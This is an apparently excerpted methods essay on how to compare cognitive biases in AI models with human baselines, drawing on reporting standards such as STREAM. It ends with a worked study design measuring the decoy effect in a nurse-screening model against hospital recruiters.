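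Most of this debate concerns ability, as in claims of "super-human" performance, but the comparisons have problems familiar from bias research. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) cites Wei and colleagues on several of them. Developers describe a model as above the human average without saying how expert the humans were. Samples are often too small. Researchers sometimes shorten the test for people to save money, which makes the human and model results harder to compare.

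STREAM is a reporting standard for tests of whether AI could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. Its items on human baselines need only small changes for a bias test.

| STREAM item on human baselines | What to add for a bias test |
|---|---|
| Number of people, their qualifications and how they were recruited | Country, occupation and whether they already knew the problem |
| Human results, their uncertainty and any differences from the AI's test | Results for each condition, and the uncertainty of the difference between the two shifts |
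| Time allowed, tools, incentives and time actually spent | What people were doing before the test |
| If there is no human baseline, the reason and another point of comparison | A statement that the result cannot show more or less bias than people |

*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) shows why these details matter. Google DeepMind's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro compared the model only with earlier Gemini models. When Reed and colleagues added published scores from human experts, Gemini was ahead on three tests and plausibly level on the other three. On one test, though, the experts had taken a harder version that required them to find every correct answer, while Gemini had to pick only one, so comparing the two scores directly would overrate the model.

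STREAM's advice on motivation is harder to apply to claims about bias. McCaslin and colleagues recommend giving participants enough time, good tools and strong incentives, because an unmotivated sample makes the human baseline too low. *TasteVal* (2026), a test of skill at designing AI experiments, follows this approach. Its organizers recruited 24 experienced researchers, paid them to study the field for 4 to 16 hours beforehand, and used the best human attempt at each task as the baseline. This makes sense when the question is whether AI can beat experts.

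A claim about bias should use the best human attempt as its baseline only if it concerns the least biased person available. If a model will replace typical recruiters, the baseline should be how much an irrelevant cue typically shifts their judgments when they have their usual motivation. Low effort can distort a bias test in either direction, since random clicking shrinks the measured shift, while haste may make people rely more on the cue.

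### Rival approaches

Some researchers favor comparing people and models item by item. *GAIN* (2026), a test of decisions in which rules conflict with goals, comes close to this. Crowd workers with job experience read the same instructions as the models and decided whether to comply, deviate or refer the matter to someone else. Seven people judged each of 1,200 scenarios, making 8,400 decisions. Matching removes differences in wording and lets researchers directly test how people and models differ. But seven answers give only a rough estimate for any one scenario, since a share near 50% has a standard error of about 19 points, and all 8,400 decisions come from one pool of workers.

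Multi-site data deal with that last problem. But the items are old, so models may have seen them in training, and researchers can't reword them without losing the match with the human results.

Others would score the model against a norm instead of against people. If a medical model changes its advice when only the wording changes, a hospital has reason to fix it even if doctors are worse. But the norm must be one that people accept. *The Impact of Cognitive Biases on Professionals' Decision-Making* recounts Gerd Gigerenzer's complaint that Kahneman and Tversky relied on a narrow view of rationality and so counted reasonable answers as errors. Without human results, readers may also compare the model with an imagined, unbiased person. *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* uses the term "anthropofabulation" for a similar habit of judging machines against an inflated idea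 of human competence.

In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) propose testing ten mental faculties, such as memory and reasoning, and reporting the percentage of people an AI system outperforms on each, rather than a single score. The people would be a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education, working with the same instructions and tools as the system. The plan covers abilities but not tendencies such as risk-taking, which they leave for later work.

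A profile that scores each bias separately is useful because a model can be more prone to framing than people but less prone to anchoring. Percentiles are harder to apply to biases because they require a reliable score for each person, which most measures of anchoring don't provide. A sample of educated adults is also a poor baseline for a model that replaces judges.

Kulveit, Leech and colleagues (2026), in *AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans*, argue that contests between AI and people steer developers towards replacing workers, and that researchers should mainly test the two together. When a model recommends and a person decides, they would measure whether people trust the model to the right degree, how well they overrule it and whether they still feel in control. They would keep tests of AI alone as a cheap first screen, followed by tests with simulated users and, before release, tests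 with real people.

This is the best approach for advisers, since a small bias in the model can become a large one if people follow it blindly. It can mislead for other claims, because a team might show little bias only because its human members ignore a very biased model. That protection would be lost if the model later worked alone.

Item-by-item matching is the best starting point for any claim that a model is more or less biased than people, because without it a difference in the test can be mistaken for a difference in bias. Multi-site samples are worth adding when the claim extends beyond one group, and teams are worth adding when people will act on the model's advice. A norm is enough when the claim is only that a model is biased.

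### Cost and arbitrariness

Good human baselines often cost less than the objection suggests. For *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), 424 online participants worked for about 53 minutes each at £15 an hour, a total of roughly £5,700 before the platform's fees. Professionals cost more. At the $200 an hour in one of STREAM's invented examples, 15 experts working for eight hours would cost $24,000 before bonuses. That is a large expense for a graduate student but a very small one for a company that wants to replace thousands of those experts' decisions.

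Researchers can't avoid the cost of human participants by simulating them. Kulveit and colleagues recommend simulated participants for early screening but warn that simulations based on language models probably underrepresent cognitive biases, which a bias baseline has to measure. A researcher who can't afford the right people can make a smaller claim instead, for example that the model's answers change with the wording.

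Naming the people, the items and the measure in advance answers the other objection, that human results vary so much that any comparison is arbitrary. The objection would be right if researchers could choose the comparison class after seeing the results, since they could then often find a group whose results supported the conclusion they wanted. With the class fixed, researchers can measure the variation by using larger samples and testing the same people repeatedly, as Kulveit and colleagues suggest.

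Two comparison classes may both be reasonable, as when a hospital could use AI to replace either junior doctors or a telephone helpline. The researcher should then test both and report both results, even if they conflict. If a claim concerns people in general, human bias may vary so widely across populations that no verdict is possible.

### A worked design: screening job applicants

Suppose a company sells a model that does the first screening of applications for nursing jobs, and wants to claim that the model is less biased than recruiters. "Biased" is too broad to test, so the company picks the decoy effect, in which a weaker third applicant affects the choice between two comparable ones. Earlier tests of this effect in models described candidates with a few numbers, so full CVs are largely untested. The claim becomes that the effect is smaller in the model than in the recruiters who now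 do the screening.

The model will replace hospital recruiters, so the company compares it with 150 of them from 15 hospitals. Students and general crowd workers would not be a suitable comparison. The recruiters use their normal software at their normal pace. They work through a batch of ordinary applications before the test applications, because on a working day they would see the test applications after reading others.

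Recruiters who take no further part in the study write 60 pairs of nurses' CVs, with different strengths in each CV. For each nurse in a pair, they also write a decoy CV that is clearly worse than that nurse's but not clearly worse than the other's. A small pilot tests whether recruiters notice which applicant is worse. It must not test whether the decoys change recruiters' choices, because keeping only the decoys that do would exaggerate their effect on people. The CVs are new, so the model can't have read them in training.

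Each recruiter sees 40 of the pairs, each with one of its two decoys, and picks one applicant to interview from each set of three. The three files appear in random order. The model receives the same files and instruction through the software that hospitals will use, with the settings planned for release. It judges every pair with each decoy in all six orders, ten times per order, for a total of 7,200 choices.

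If the software turns CVs into a table before the model reads them, the main comparison should give the model the tables and recruiters the original CVs, because that is what each will read in practice. A smaller group of recruiters could read the tables too, which would show whether the format explains any difference between the model's results and the recruiters'.

The main result is a gap in percentage points. It is a nurse's share of the choices between the two main candidates when the decoy favours her, minus her share when the decoy favours her rival. The company also reports how often the model and the recruiters picked the decoy, refused to choose or took the first file, since a useless model that always took the first file would also have a gap of zero.

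The next table gives a rough breakdown of the error in the difference between the model's gap and the recruiters' gap. The standard deviations are guesses that a pilot study should replace.

| Source of error | Assumption | Contribution to the squared standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Hospitals differ | Standard deviation of 5 points, 15 hospitals | 1.7 |
| Recruiters differ | Standard deviation of 20 points, 150 recruiters | 2.7 |
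| Each recruiter's choices vary | 6,000 choices | 1.7 |
| Some pairs affect the model and recruiters differently | Standard deviation of 15 points, 60 pairs | 3.8 |
| The model's choices vary | 7,200 choices | 1.4 |

The total variance is about 11, so the standard error is about 3.3 points and the 95% interval is plus or minus 6.5 points. If the true difference is 10 points, the study has about an 85% chance of detecting it. The pairs of CVs contribute the most variance, so writing more pairs would help more than running the model again. To show that the model and recruiters are equally susceptible, to within 5 points, the company would need nearly four times as many hospitals, recruiters, pairs and choices.

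**Decision rule.** Before collecting data, the company publishes the claim, the measure and the wording it will use for each outcome. If the interval for the difference includes zero, the company will say that it could not determine whether the model or the recruiters were more susceptible. If hospitals later let recruiters make the final choice after seeing the model's recommendation, the company will need a new comparison of recruiters with and without the model.

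If the recruiters' gap turns out to be 18 points and the model's 6, the company could write: "Adding a weaker third applicant shifted recruiters' choices between two comparable applicants for nursing jobs by 18 percentage points, and shifted the choices of the release version of our model by 6 (difference 12 points, 95% interval 5.5 to 18.5). The 150 recruiters came from 15 hospitals and worked at their usual pace with their usual software. They and the model judged the same 60 pairs of CVs."
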